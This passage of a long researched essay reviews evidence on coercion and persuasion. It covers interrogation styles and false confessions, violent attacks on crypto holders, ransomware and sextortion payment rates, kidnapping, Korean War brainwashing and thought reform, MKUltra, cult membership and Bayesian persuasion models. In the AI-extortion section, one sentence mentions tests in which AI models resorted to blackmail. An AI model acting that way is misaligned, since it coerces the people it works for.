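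The experiments also measure only confessions, which are just one of the things an interrogator may want. The experimenter asks the student to sign a prepared statement, which even an innocent student can do. So the experiments are good evidence against using pressure to get confessions, but much weaker evidence about using it to get checkable information. They become relevant to intelligence when nobody can check the answer, as with al-Libi's claim about Iraq.

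### Accusing suspects or asking them what happened

Most research comparing methods of questioning is about two styles used by police. In the accusatorial style, the questioner assumes that the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. The best-known version is the Reid technique, which its developers have taught to hundreds of thousands of investigators. The investigator first decides whether the suspect is lying, partly from signs such as slouching or looking away. If he decides that the suspect is lying, he states that the suspect is guilty, interrupts denials, presents evidence that may be false, and then offers moral excuses. Finally he asks the suspect to choose between two versions of the crime, for example that it was cold-blooded or that it was an accident, and does not offer innocence as a choice.

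The first step is unreliable. Kassin and colleagues report that people who judge from behaviour whether someone is lying are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that training and experience make little difference. Interrogators who begin this way will question some innocent people as though they were guilty.

In the information-gathering style, the questioner tries to find out what happened. Police in England and Wales adopted a version called PEACE in the early 1990s, after courts overturned several convictions in terrorism cases. The interviewer prepares, builds rapport, explains the procedure, asks for a full account, closes the interview and evaluates it afterwards. The interviewer can still keep asking after a suspect refuses to answer, and confront him with evidence that contradicts his story. In the United States, an interrogation group led by the FBI has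 supported research on similar methods for use with important detainees.

In 2012, the psychologist Christian Meissner and colleagues published a review of studies comparing the accusatorial and information-gathering styles. The field studies, based on real interrogations, suggested that both styles got more confessions than direct questioning, which means asking whether the person did it. Nobody knew how many of those confessions were true. In the experiments they reviewed, the researchers did know, and the results favoured information-gathering.

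Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, updated the experimental part of that review, combining 29 experiments, most of them with US college students. The odds that an innocent person would confess were 4.4 times as high under accusatorial questioning as under information-gathering questioning (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11). For example, if 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33% would confess in an accusatorial one, though the data are consistent with anything from 16% to 55%.

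The results for guilty people are less clear. Accusatorial questioning seemed to produce fewer true confessions than information-gathering, with odds 0.55 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.29 to 1.05, which includes no difference. The plain-language summary nevertheless presents this difference as a finding. The evidence is firmer that accusatorial questioners who lied about the evidence or exaggerated it got significantly fewer true confessions than information-gathering interviewers. Information-gathering also clearly produced more true confessions than direct questioning, with odds 2.4 times as high.

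An interrogator can choose between the two styles without settling the question about guilty suspects, because accusing people produces many more false confessions and there is no sign that it makes up for this with more true ones. Catlin and colleagues warn that journals may have been less willing to publish experiments that found no difference, so the real gap could be smaller. The experiments show that a cooperative style works better than bullying and bluffing. None of them included torture, so they make it plausible, but don't prove, that a cooperative style would also work better than torture.

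### Recorded interviews with terrorism suspects

Students accused of cheating have little reason to hold out, but the strongest argument for harsh methods concerns people who have such a reason. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), Laurence Alison and colleagues studied rapport with such people, using 418 video recordings of British police interviewing terrorism suspects who were all later convicted. Observers rated how well the interviewer showed respect, listened and accepted the suspect's right to choose whether to talk. They also rated both people's behaviour and how much useful information the suspect gave, which the researchers called the yield.

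Suspects tended to engage with interviewers who showed more of these skills, and those who engaged gave more information. Even a little sarcasm, judgement or hostility from the interviewer was associated with less cooperation and a lower yield. Suspects were a far more relevant sample than college students, and the study measured information rather than signatures. But yield measures how much a suspect disclosed, whether or not it was true.

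The recordings also can't establish that rapport causes suspects to talk, though the word "rapport" in the title can suggest it. Suppose that before Ben interviews Ana, she has already decided to tell him everything. He has no reason to lose his temper, so an observer will see a respectful interviewer and a talkative suspect, even though his manner had no effect on her. If she has decided to say nothing, he may become sarcastic by the third hour, and the observer will see a hostile interviewer who gets no information. A lawyer's advice or the strength of the evidence could produce a similar pattern by affecting both of them.

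Experimental evidence indicates that the questioner's attitude has some effect of its own. In a study described by Kassin and colleagues, some students committed a mock crime and others did not, and researchers led the people questioning them to expect either guilt or innocence. Those who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. Their suspects then sounded more defensive, and people who listened to the tapes were more inclined to think them guilty, even when they were innocent. Because the researchers had created the expectations, the suspects' behaviour could not have caused them. This resembles what happened to Glenn Carle, whose superiors took his prisoner's silence as proof that the prisoner was hiding something. The experiment also suggests that some of the hostility in police recordings probably makes suspects less cooperative, though it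 can't show how much.

For *Interviewing High Value Detainees* (2014), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 64 practitioners and detainees about interrogations they remembered. In their accounts, detainees were about 14 times as likely to disclose information early in the interview when the interviewer had built rapport. Detainees know things that no recording shows, such as when and why they decided to talk. But interviewers may prefer to remember that their own skill made a detainee talk, and detainees may find it easier to say that they responded to respect than that they were afraid. A ratio as large as 14 from such a small group is also very uncertain.

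Police forces could get much better evidence than this. A force that planned to train all its interviewers in rapport-based questioning could randomly choose which officers to train first, randomly assign cases to trained and untrained officers, and later check the suspects' statements against the physical evidence. The ethical objections that rule out an experiment on torture would not apply, since every suspect would receive a lawful interview.

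## Extortion, ransom and robbery: threats for things that can be checked

A robber who demands a transfer of money can see whether it arrives, while a police interviewer can question a suspect for hours and still not know whether the answers are true. Crimes like this robbery are common enough to be counted, though most of the victims give up money rather than a secret they would suffer a great deal to protect.

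### Violent attacks on holders of cryptocurrency

The closest real equivalent of Ben's problem with Ana's password is an attack on someone who owns cryptocurrency, digital money that anyone with the right secret key can send to anyone else. The security researcher Olejnik notes in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that when owners keep the key at home, no bank stands in the way, so an attacker only has to force them to transfer the money. Owners call these crimes "wrench attacks", after a comic strip about using a $5 wrench instead of hacking to get a secret. In one case, five men held a couple and their three children in their home near Le Mans for 40 minutes to get an access code (Loupia, *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto et sept suspects*, 2026).

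*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024), the first academic study of the subject, found 105 attacks in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 and failed in 29, a success rate of 71% excluding the six attacks whose outcome is unclear. Success meant getting the money, the device that stored the key, or the information needed to use it. A few attackers drugged their victims, so not every success shows that a threat worked.

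Some attempts failed because the wallet was empty, and others because the victim gave false details or refused. In two cases, the victim made the transfer through a cryptocurrency exchange that held transfers for 24 hours, which gave the victim time to report what had happened and stop the payment.

In Baliga and Ely's model, a calculating person gives up a password only if one more period of pain would be worse than losing it. Armed robbery usually meets that condition, since few people value their savings more than their lives. The robber's promise to stop is also easier to believe, because once he has the money he wants to leave before the police arrive. The promise is less believable if he suspects that there is a second wallet, and a victim who has only one cannot prove that there isn't another.

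More recent figures suggest that attackers now fail much more often. According to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026), the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that 67% of attempts ended in a payment in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 through late June. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of indiscriminate attacks in France, which replaced earlier attacks on carefully chosen targets.

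If that is right, the threats may be as effective as ever. For example, if they work on 70% of people who have money to hand over, a 26% success rate would mean that only about 37% of targets had any. But Chainalysis also links the wave to stolen tax records listing people's names, addresses and holdings, which should have helped attackers choose targets with money. More attackers also now go after relatives, who may not know the password, and police rescues or blocked transfers could explain some of the decline.

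The fall in the success rate has not made the crime less profitable overall. Attackers took more than $30 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a record $58 million in all of 2025.

### What unreported attacks do to the success rate

All these percentages depend on which attacks become public. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two of these to the police. Some feared that a report would identify them as cryptocurrency owners and attract more criminals, and others did not think the police would help.

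Official figures suggest a similar gap. Chainalysis had logged 30 publicly known cases in France by mid-2026, but the interior minister said in late June that the authorities had documented more than 70. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK found only 52 worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. The minister may have used a looser definition or a longer period.

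Missing cases distort the success rate unless attackers' successes and failures are equally likely to be reported, and there is no reason to expect that they are. If attackers really succeed half the time, the published rate will be 67% when successes are twice as likely as failures to become public, and 33% when failures are twice as likely. The published rate could plausibly be too low, because a victim who quietly paid may never tell anyone, while a dramatic rescue makes the news. It could also be too high, because someone who slammed the door on two strangers may not think it worth reporting.

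Loss totals are even harder to interpret. CertiK's figure of about $124 million for the first half of 2026 combines the money criminals took, including funds later recovered, with money they demanded but didn't get. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* (2026) counted 72 attacks in 2025 and describes violence as a "structural risk" of owning digital assets. CertiK acknowledges that its count probably misses cases. It also sells security services to people who hold such assets, which doesn't make the count wrong but is a reason for some suspicion about its choice of headline figure.

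### How often ransomware victims pay

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation out of its files by encrypting them. The criminals demand payment for the key that unlocks the files, often by a deadline. Many also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some make only that threat, without encrypting anything.

Several sources estimate how many victims pay. Sophos, which sells security products, surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, reports on its own clients in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Chainalysis divides the payments it can see on public blockchains by the number of claimed attacks, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the results. The telecoms company Verizon publishes an estimate in its annual report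 on data breaches, which Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* (2026) quotes.

| Estimate | Which victims it covers | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations whose files the criminals had encrypted | 48% in the 2026 survey, about the same as in recent years |
| Verizon, via Paubox | Organisations in its data on breaches | 35% in 2024, 31% in 2025 |
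| Chainalysis, via Computing | All claimed attacks | 79% in 2022, about 63% in 2024, 29% in 2025 |
| Coveware | Its own clients | A record low in the second quarter of 2026 |

Coveware's previous record, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware*, was 23% in the third quarter of 2025.

The Chainalysis series shows by far the largest fall, but it is the least trustworthy. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that the number of payments stayed roughly level in 2025 while attacks rose. The 50% rise in attacks would lower the payment rate from 63% to 42%, not to 29%, so the published figures are not quite consistent. Gangs also have a reason to exaggerate how many organisations they have attacked.

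The payments for the latest year are also likely to be incomplete, because Chainalysis keeps finding more addresses that belong to criminals. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. If the estimate of ransomware payments is also revised upward, the 29% will rise.

The share of victims who pay has probably fallen, since three of the four estimates show a fall, but probably by much less than the Chainalysis figures suggest. As with the attacks on cryptocurrency holders, the lower success rate hardly changed the gangs' total income, because the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, according to Computing. Estimates of the median also vary widely, and the Sophos survey put it at $769,000.

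### Backups, and promises nobody can check

An organisation with a good backup can restore its files without the key, so backups should weaken the threat. In the Sophos survey, 66% of organisations with encrypted files recovered data from backups, 12 percentage points more than a year earlier. But the share who paid stayed close to its usual level of about half. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% must have both paid and used backups. They may have paid because restoring everything would have taken too long, or because the gang had also copied their data.

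Victims are less likely to pay when the criminals have only copied data, even though a backup does not protect against publication. Among Coveware's clients, 19% paid in such cases in the third quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. One reason may be that publication is often less damaging than being unable to operate. The other is that a victim who pays a gang to delete stolen data can never check that it has done so, whereas one who buys a key can see whether it unlocks the files. The gang can keep a copy and demand more money later. Coveware says its clients increasingly worry about what will happen after they pay.

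Coveware's business is advising victims, so it would benefit if they believed that paying without expert help was dangerous. Its clients may also be less likely to pay than other victims, because an organisation that has decided to pay immediately has less need of an adviser.

### Sextortion and the ratchet

In sextortion, someone threatens to share sexual images of a person unless that person meets their demands. In a survey by Thorn, a US organisation that works against child sexual abuse, 62% of victims had complied.

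Whether complying helped them is much less clear. The campaign group Fight the New Drug summarises survey results in which the threats continued for 64% of those who complied and became more frequent for 68%, presumably of those who were still being threatened. The ratchet effect would predict this, especially as the offender still has the original image.

Thorn's survey is only weak evidence that blocking the offender works better than complying. Only 45% of the victims who tried blocking said that the contact went on, but victims with more persistent offenders may have been more likely to give in, and at least a quarter of the victims both blocked the offender and complied at some point.

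Some offenders carry out their threats. Thorn's *Sextortion*, a report on a 2017 survey, cites an earlier survey in which 45% of perpetrators did so. In the results that Fight the New Drug summarises, offenders carried out their threats or tried to in nearly a third of cases. The figure was 38% when the victim knew the offender in person and 20% when they had met online. An angry former partner may want revenge more than anything the victim could hand over, whereas a stranger who wants money gains little from publishing the image and loses his only leverage by doing so.

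These surveys also mix very different crimes. In *Sextortion*, a survey of 1,631 people by the Crimes Against Children Research Center, 83% of respondents were female, and many had been threatened by a partner after a real relationship. Almost 99% of the 942 cases in Digital Forensics' *Sextortion Report 2025* (2025) involved a demand for money. In that sample, too, 62% of victims complied. The company advises victims not to pay, which is probably right, and to seek professional help, which is a service it sells. But the people who hire such a company are likely to be those for whom the threats did not stop.

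### Kidnappers and their deadlines

Kidnappers endanger one person to put pressure on another. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the attacks on French cryptocurrency holders in the first half of 2026 targeted a relative. *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* (Garcia, 2026) describes an earlier case in which kidnappers allegedly doused an influencer's father in petrol and forced him into the boot of a car.

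Whoever pays a ransom has to trust the kidnapper to release the hostage and not to ask for more. Magnus Gäfgen collected a million euros for a boy he had already killed. The economist Anja Shortland, who has studied the market for kidnap insurance, describes how professional negotiators bargain slowly and concede less each time to convince the kidnappers that the family has nothing left. A family that quickly pays the full sum may lead them to think it has more.

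Kidnappers are also under time pressure, because the longer they hold someone, the more likely the police are to find them. In January 2025, a gang kidnapped David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and his wife, and demanded €10 million. According to BeInCrypto, police rescued them both after two days.

An extortionist can change his deadline, unlike the questioner in Baliga and Ely's model. If Ben tells Ana that she must pay by midnight, he will still want the money after midnight, so a calm target would doubt the deadline. In the Sophos survey, more than half of the organisations that paid negotiated a lower price than the gang first demanded.

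An invented deadline works mainly by preventing that calm. The target has less time to check the story or ask anyone else about it, and criminals often forbid her to ask. In 2023 Charlotte Cowles, who wrote a personal finance column, put $50,000 in a shoebox and handed it to a stranger. She later wrote in New York magazine that callers posing as government officials had kept her on the phone for hours, told her that her family was in danger and instructed her not to tell her husband. A two-minute conversation with him might have protected her, even though her knowledge of money did not.

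A compulsory delay can protect even someone who has already given in, as it did in the two cases where an exchange held the transfer for a day. It would work less well if attackers held their victims until the delay ended. But if attackers know about the delay in advance, many will probably choose someone else.

### Extortion with the help of AI

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded $1 million, which he soon reduced to $50,000. DeStefano was at a dance studio with her other daughter, and while she kept the man talking, other parents called the emergency services and reached her husband. The 15-year-old was safe on a skiing trip, and DeStefano paid nothing. She told a US Senate subcommittee that June that the caller had used AI to copy her daughter's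 voice. The evidence for this is her certainty that she heard her daughter, but a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's crying for her child's.

Most people would first check by listening to the voice, and a good copy will fool them. A parent can still check by calling the child's own phone, so the caller's success still depends on preventing that call.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. The AI helped set each ransom based on the victim's finances and wrote notes designed to frighten the victims. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid. A person chose to commit this crime, unlike in the tests where AI models themselves resorted to blackmail.

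The most important change may be that each threat now takes less work. *Online sextortion*, a study of ten years of victims' reports, notes that some offenders have no compromising material and send threats in bulk by email. If such an offender writes to a million people and only one in ten thousand pays, that still brings in a hundred payments. Until recently, threats written for each target took too much work to send on that scale. Offenders can now use AI to write them and, as Thorn points out, to make a fake sexual image of someone who never took a real one.

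## Attempts to change beliefs by force

An extortionist doesn't care whether his victim thinks he deserves the money, as long as she pays. Some governments, however, have wanted to change prisoners' beliefs as well as their behavior. During the Korean War (1950–1953), Chinese officers tried to convert captured soldiers to Communism, and many Americans feared that the Chinese had found a method nobody could resist.

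The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 as a translation of a Chinese phrase, according to *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a history of the idea. American prisoners soon made the word famous. *On 'modified human agents'* reports that Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured airmen publicly confessed in 1952 to using germ warfare against North Korea. After the armistice, 21 Americans and one Briton chose to live in China instead of going home.

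### How many American prisoners cooperated

The main official account is the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955). The enemy captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came home. Edgar Schein, one of the psychologists who assessed the returning men, later reviewed the evidence. His *Brainwashing* (1960) explains that the share who collaborated depends heavily on how collaboration is defined.

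| What a prisoner might do | How many Americans did it |
|---|---|
| Collaborate at least once | Between 10% and 70%, depending on the definition |
| Sign a germ-warfare confession | 38 of 78 men under duress |
| Come under suspicion of a serious offence | 192 of the 4,428 who came home (4%) |
| Refuse to go home | 21, or about 0.5% of the survivors |
| Convert to Communism | "Virtually none", according to Schein |

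Much of the prisoners' collaboration in Korea was trivial. Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, a review of a book by the sociologist Albert Biderman, gives the example of prisoners who had to write home on paper printed with doves of peace.

The Chinese obtained more serious help mainly by controlling prisoners' food, medicine and company. They removed officers and natural leaders, and they used so many informers that prisoners stopped confiding in each other. A man deciding whether to sign a peace petition had nobody to ask how the Chinese might use it. Schein thinks most collaborators were trying to survive and judged badly because they were so isolated. He does not think most of them agreed with their captors. The compulsory lectures convinced hardly anyone. In one, the lecturer made a claim the Americans knew was false, that very few of them owned cars.

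The committee thought that few of the 21 who stayed were sincere converts. Some had informed on other prisoners and had good reason to fear going home. This conclusion suited the Pentagon, which did not want to admit that an American might prefer China. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, later said that he stayed to escape racial discrimination. According to Military Wiki, he married in China and returned to the United States in 1966, when the Cultural Revolution had made China increasingly hostile to Westerners. Most of the others also went back eventually, according to *List of American and British defectors in the Korean War*.

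### Why 14,000 Chinese prisoners refused to go home

The United Nations side held about 21,000 Chinese prisoners, and the United States ran a programme to turn them against Communism. Two-thirds of them, more than 14,000 men, refused to return to China and went to Taiwan. Refusing to go home is a poor measure of conversion, because by that measure American indoctrination would have been more than a hundred times as effective as Chinese indoctrination.

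In *The Hijacked War*, the historian David Cheng Chang gives a different explanation. American, Chinese Communist and Chinese Nationalist intelligence services all estimated that about 3,000 committed anti-Communists controlled the other prisoners. These men coerced others into anti-Communist activities, which gave those prisoners reason to fear punishment in China whatever they believed. Between the armistice and the final release, 440 men whom the Americans had counted as refusing to return asked to go back.

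Some of the other 11,000 or so must have had their own reasons for preferring Taiwan. But the camps show that force can get thousands of people to make a public, nearly irreversible choice without necessarily changing their beliefs.

### Biderman on false confessions

Biderman studied the captured airmen for the US Air Force. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, he reports that about half of the 235 who returned had faced attempts to make them confess to crimes they had not committed. He distinguishes making a prisoner compliant from teaching him what to say.

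The interrogators made men compliant through isolation, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours and control over everything the men saw and did. Biderman found nothing new in these methods, which police and inquisitors had used for centuries. He reports that attempts involving violence were particularly likely to fail completely. That may be partly because interrogators hit the men who were already refusing, as the Inquisition in Toledo tortured the suspects who had not confessed.

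According to Biderman, these attempts often took so long at least as much because the prisoner was hard to teach as because he resisted. The Chinese wanted him not only to sign a confession but also to describe the crime in detail, present it as part of a political conspiracy, and thank his captors for changing his mind. They seldom told him this directly, so he had to guess what crime they had in mind and invent a story that matched the ones other prisoners were inventing. One attempt lasted two years. Biderman thinks the interrogators could have got confessions for propaganda much faster by saying what they wanted, as some North Koreans did.

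Biderman ranks the possible responses from refusing to talk at all to accepting the guilt as real and making choices that show commitment to the captor. Most of the men who faced long and intensive pressure ended up in between. For example, some wrote a confession but refused to sign it, and others filled theirs with obvious contradictions. Nobody reached the final response, and none of the few who received the full treatment behaved entirely like the "repentant criminal" the Chinese wanted.

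These men had strong reasons to deny ever believing their confessions, because the armed forces were investigating returned prisoners for misconduct. Biderman's evidence is therefore more reliable about what they did than about what they privately thought. Even so, a man who had come to see himself as a war criminal would probably have shown some sign of it after his release.

### Coercive persuasion and thought reform

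The best evidence that force can change beliefs comes from Western civilians held in Chinese prisons rather than from soldiers. Schein calls what happened to them "coercive persuasion" and divides it into two stages. In "unfreezing", the captors wore down the prisoner's health, cut him off from everyone he knew and attacked his self-image. In "changing", he found a way out by learning to see his past as his captors saw it.

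Schein thinks that cellmates mattered most. The authorities put the prisoner with several Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform and who demanded a sincere confession day and night. Over weeks or months, he came to think that they really believed what they were saying. He might then decide that his letters about a trip through farmland had given the enemy economic information, and that he was guilty after all. Once he started to confess in this way, his cellmates became friendly and his isolation ended.

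According to Schein, it is virtually impossible to resist several people who all hold the same view. The evidence he cites, Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, supports a weaker claim. Asch had a group unanimously give wrong answers to easy questions about the lengths of lines. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, and about a quarter of them never did. Some of those who gave in said afterwards that they had known the right answer. Prisoners in a cell are under much more pressure than participants in a laboratory, but they too may go along with a group without believing what it says.

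The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who called the process "thought reform", interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s. Lifton argued that the captor must control all communication, including what the prisoner hears, reads and can safely say. Repeated confession then builds up guilt until the old identity seems to die and a new one takes its place. He called some of the Westerners "apparent converts" and others "apparent resisters", because what they said on release was a poor guide to how much they had changed. Some who thought they had resisted had absorbed more than they realised.

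Schein also judges inner change by what lasted after release. Some prisoners took back their confessions as soon as they were free, so they had probably only complied. Of those who came out sounding like Communists, several later wondered how they could have believed it, and several others wavered between the two sides. A few went on believing for years that they had been guilty and that China had treated them leniently. Schein concludes that real change required an unusually effective prison and some predisposition in the prisoner, and that it lasted only if it fitted the prisoner's other values and people at home supported it.

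Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process. With so few cases, and no comparison group, we can't tell how many of the lasting converts were already moving towards the left before their arrest.

### The CIA's search for mind control

Biderman and Schein both concluded that the Chinese had no secret method. The CIA nevertheless spent years looking for one. Its best-known programme, MKULTRA, began in 1953 under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb and paid for research on drugs, hypnosis and other methods, often using people who had not consented. The agency cut the programme back after its inspector general criticised the secret testing in 1963. Gottlieb eventually decided that the drugs and techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in operations. In a 2026 statement to the House *Task Force on Declassification of Federal Secrets*, the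 journalist Tom O'Neill said that the CIA's representatives told Congress in 1977 that the effort had been a colossal failure.

One of the researchers it funded, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, tried to erase patients' habits of thought and replace them. At a hospital in Montreal, he gave them intensive electroshock and long periods of drug-induced sleep, and repeatedly played them recorded messages. *Ewen D. Cameron*, a biographical article, notes that patients later described lasting harm and that some successfully sued. Many lost memories, but there is no good evidence that Cameron could replace their old beliefs with ones he chose.

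The surviving records are a poor basis for judging the whole MKUltra programme. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had most of the files destroyed in 1973. About 20,000 pages survived because they were stored with financial records, so they contain more about who received money than about what anyone discovered. *US Congressional hearing examines CIA's use of universities, hospitals, prisons* (IANS, 2026) reports that O'Neill and the historian Stephen Kinzer told Congress that key parts of the programme remain hidden. *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents* (Cathell, 2026) reports that the agency has found more records and is working to release them.

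O'Neill doubts the CIA's claim that it failed. He found papers in which the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West told the agency that he could use hypnosis to replace a true memory with a false one. West may have done so, since researchers on military survival courses used a single photograph to plant a stranger's face in many trainees' memories. But West was reporting to the people who paid him, and a false memory of one event is a much smaller change than a new set of loyalties. The CIA's later interrogations also suggest that it had not secretly learned to change a prisoner's loyalties. It waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times, and he still lied about bin Laden's courier.

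### People who join and leave high-control groups

In the 1970s, the debate about brainwashing turned to new religious movements such as the Unification Church, whose members were called Moonies by outsiders. Some parents who believed these groups had taken over their children's minds paid "deprogrammers" to seize the children and argue them out of their beliefs. The psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied returned prisoners with Schein, became the best-known expert witness arguing that such groups used coercive persuasion.

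The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent had no further involvement. Eight per cent joined for more than a week, but fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Most people who leave such groups do so without a deprogrammer. Another sociologist, Stuart Wright, interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left one of three groups. Only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them, while 67% felt wiser for the experience.

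Former members whom deprogrammers had removed were more likely than those who left by themselves to say they had been brainwashed. The deprogrammers may have taught them to see it that way. But parents may have been more likely to hire a deprogrammer when a group had an especially strong influence on their child, so the people who left by themselves may not be typical.

In 1987 the American Psychological Association rejected a report by a task force that Singer led, saying that it lacked scientific rigour. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought critics had dismissed the idea of brainwashing too quickly. He used it to explain why some committed members find it so hard to leave, not why people join, so a low recruitment rate does not count against it.

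Barker's figures are strong evidence against a technique that works on almost anyone, but much weaker evidence about captivity, because people at the workshops could go home. Zablocki's version is harder to test, since a member who stays for twenty years may believe the doctrine or may be afraid of losing a spouse, a home and a job. Both sides of the dispute also have interests to protect. The New World Encyclopedia, for example, whose publisher has ties to the Unification Church, calls brainwashing "more a fiction than a reality".

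### The cost of changing one mind

Changing a belief by force takes an enormous amount of work. If five cellmates each spent eight hours a day for a year on one prisoner, they would put in 14,600 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. If one prisoner in ten were still convinced some years after release, each lasting convert would take about 73 years of work, not counting that of guards and interrogators. These numbers are invented, but they are not high by the standards of Schein's account. China could supply this much labor because the cellmates were prisoners too, and helping to reform someone else was part of their own reform.

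Applying a weaker version of these methods to a whole country takes less effort per person but seems to change beliefs less deeply. Chinese Communists claimed that during special campaigns they could mobilise 15% of the population to persuade the other 85%, or about one persuader for every six people. Visitors saw extraordinary conformity. Yet when Mao invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, people voiced so much of it that Schein took this as a sign that many attitudes had not changed.

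A captor can confine people, make them listen and punish them for disagreeing. But the punishment also gives them a reason to pretend to agree, so the harder he pushes, the less he can learn from their agreement. For example, a captor who locked a woman up until she renounced her brother would have to release her to find out whether she meant it.

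## Theoretical arguments about the limits of persuasion

A speaker who uses no force gives the listener no reason to fake agreement, but he also can't compel her if she isn't convinced. His success depends partly on how she handles what he tells her, and if she handles evidence perfectly, no amount of skill can raise it above a certain limit.

### The prosecutor and the rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start out believing it is 0.3. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and revises her beliefs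 by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty and there is no investigation, the judge acquits them all. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. The judge knows that half of the defendants reported "guilty" are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

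He cannot get a 61st conviction, because the judge convicts only when at least half of the people with the same evidence against them are guilty, and with 30 guilty people such groups can contain at most 60 people in total. In other words, her beliefs after the investigation must average to her initial belief (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3).

In general, the speaker's highest possible chance of persuading the listener is the prior divided by the threshold, up to a maximum of 1. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) uses this formula as its benchmark. If the judge insisted on a probability of 0.9, the prosecutor could win a conviction in at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of cases, only slightly more than the 30% he would get by telling the whole truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the ceiling also holds if the speaker can lie or keep quiet about what he finds, because a rational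 listener allows for that.

Suppose one in 100 callers who tell Ana they are from the IT department is telling the truth, and she gives out her password only if she is at least 95% sure a caller is genuine. Then at most 1.05% of these callers can get it, and almost all of those must be genuine. An impostor can succeed no more than about once in 1,900 calls. If impostors learned to imitate the IT staff better than that, sounding like the IT staff would be weaker evidence, and Ana would stop giving her password to anyone who called.

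This protection depends on Ana knowing how good impostors are. She has learned what liars can fake from dealing with human ones, so a much more capable liar could succeed far more often than once in 1,900 until she learned what it could fake. Jennifer DeStefano mistook a sobbing voice on the phone for her daughter's because, until recently, hardly anyone else could have produced it.

### How real listeners differ from the judge

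People also make mistakes with evidence, which can raise or lower the limit on how far they can be persuaded. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) summarises a model by De Clippel and Zhang in which the listener behaves as if she first worked out the correct probability and then distorted it. If the judge treats a probability of 0.4 as though it were 0.5, the prosecutor can get 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of defendants convicted. If she is too cautious and treats 0.6 as though it were 0.5, he can get only 50%. Releasing information in stages never helps the persuader with a listener who follows Bayes's rule, but Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it can help with one who doesn't.

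A speaker has to know a listener's quirks to profit from them. Robertson studies a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain from persuasion, even if her aversion is very strong, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. In the simple example, if he designs the investigation for a threshold of 0.5 and hers is 0.6, no "guilty" report reaches her threshold and she acquits all 100 defendants. According to *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), a speaker who wrongly treats a biased listener as rational may leave her better off, or may accidentally push her into a choice that is bad for both of them.

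A speaker can also offer a new interpretation of facts that listeners already know. In the model in *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), listeners find an interpretation more convincing when it fits what they already know. This limits the speaker's influence, because the interpretations that fit best change beliefs least. He does better if he can give each listener a different interpretation in private, as a chatbot could. Competition between speakers doesn't necessarily help the listener, because it pushes speakers towards interpretations that fit the data so well that she learns little from it.

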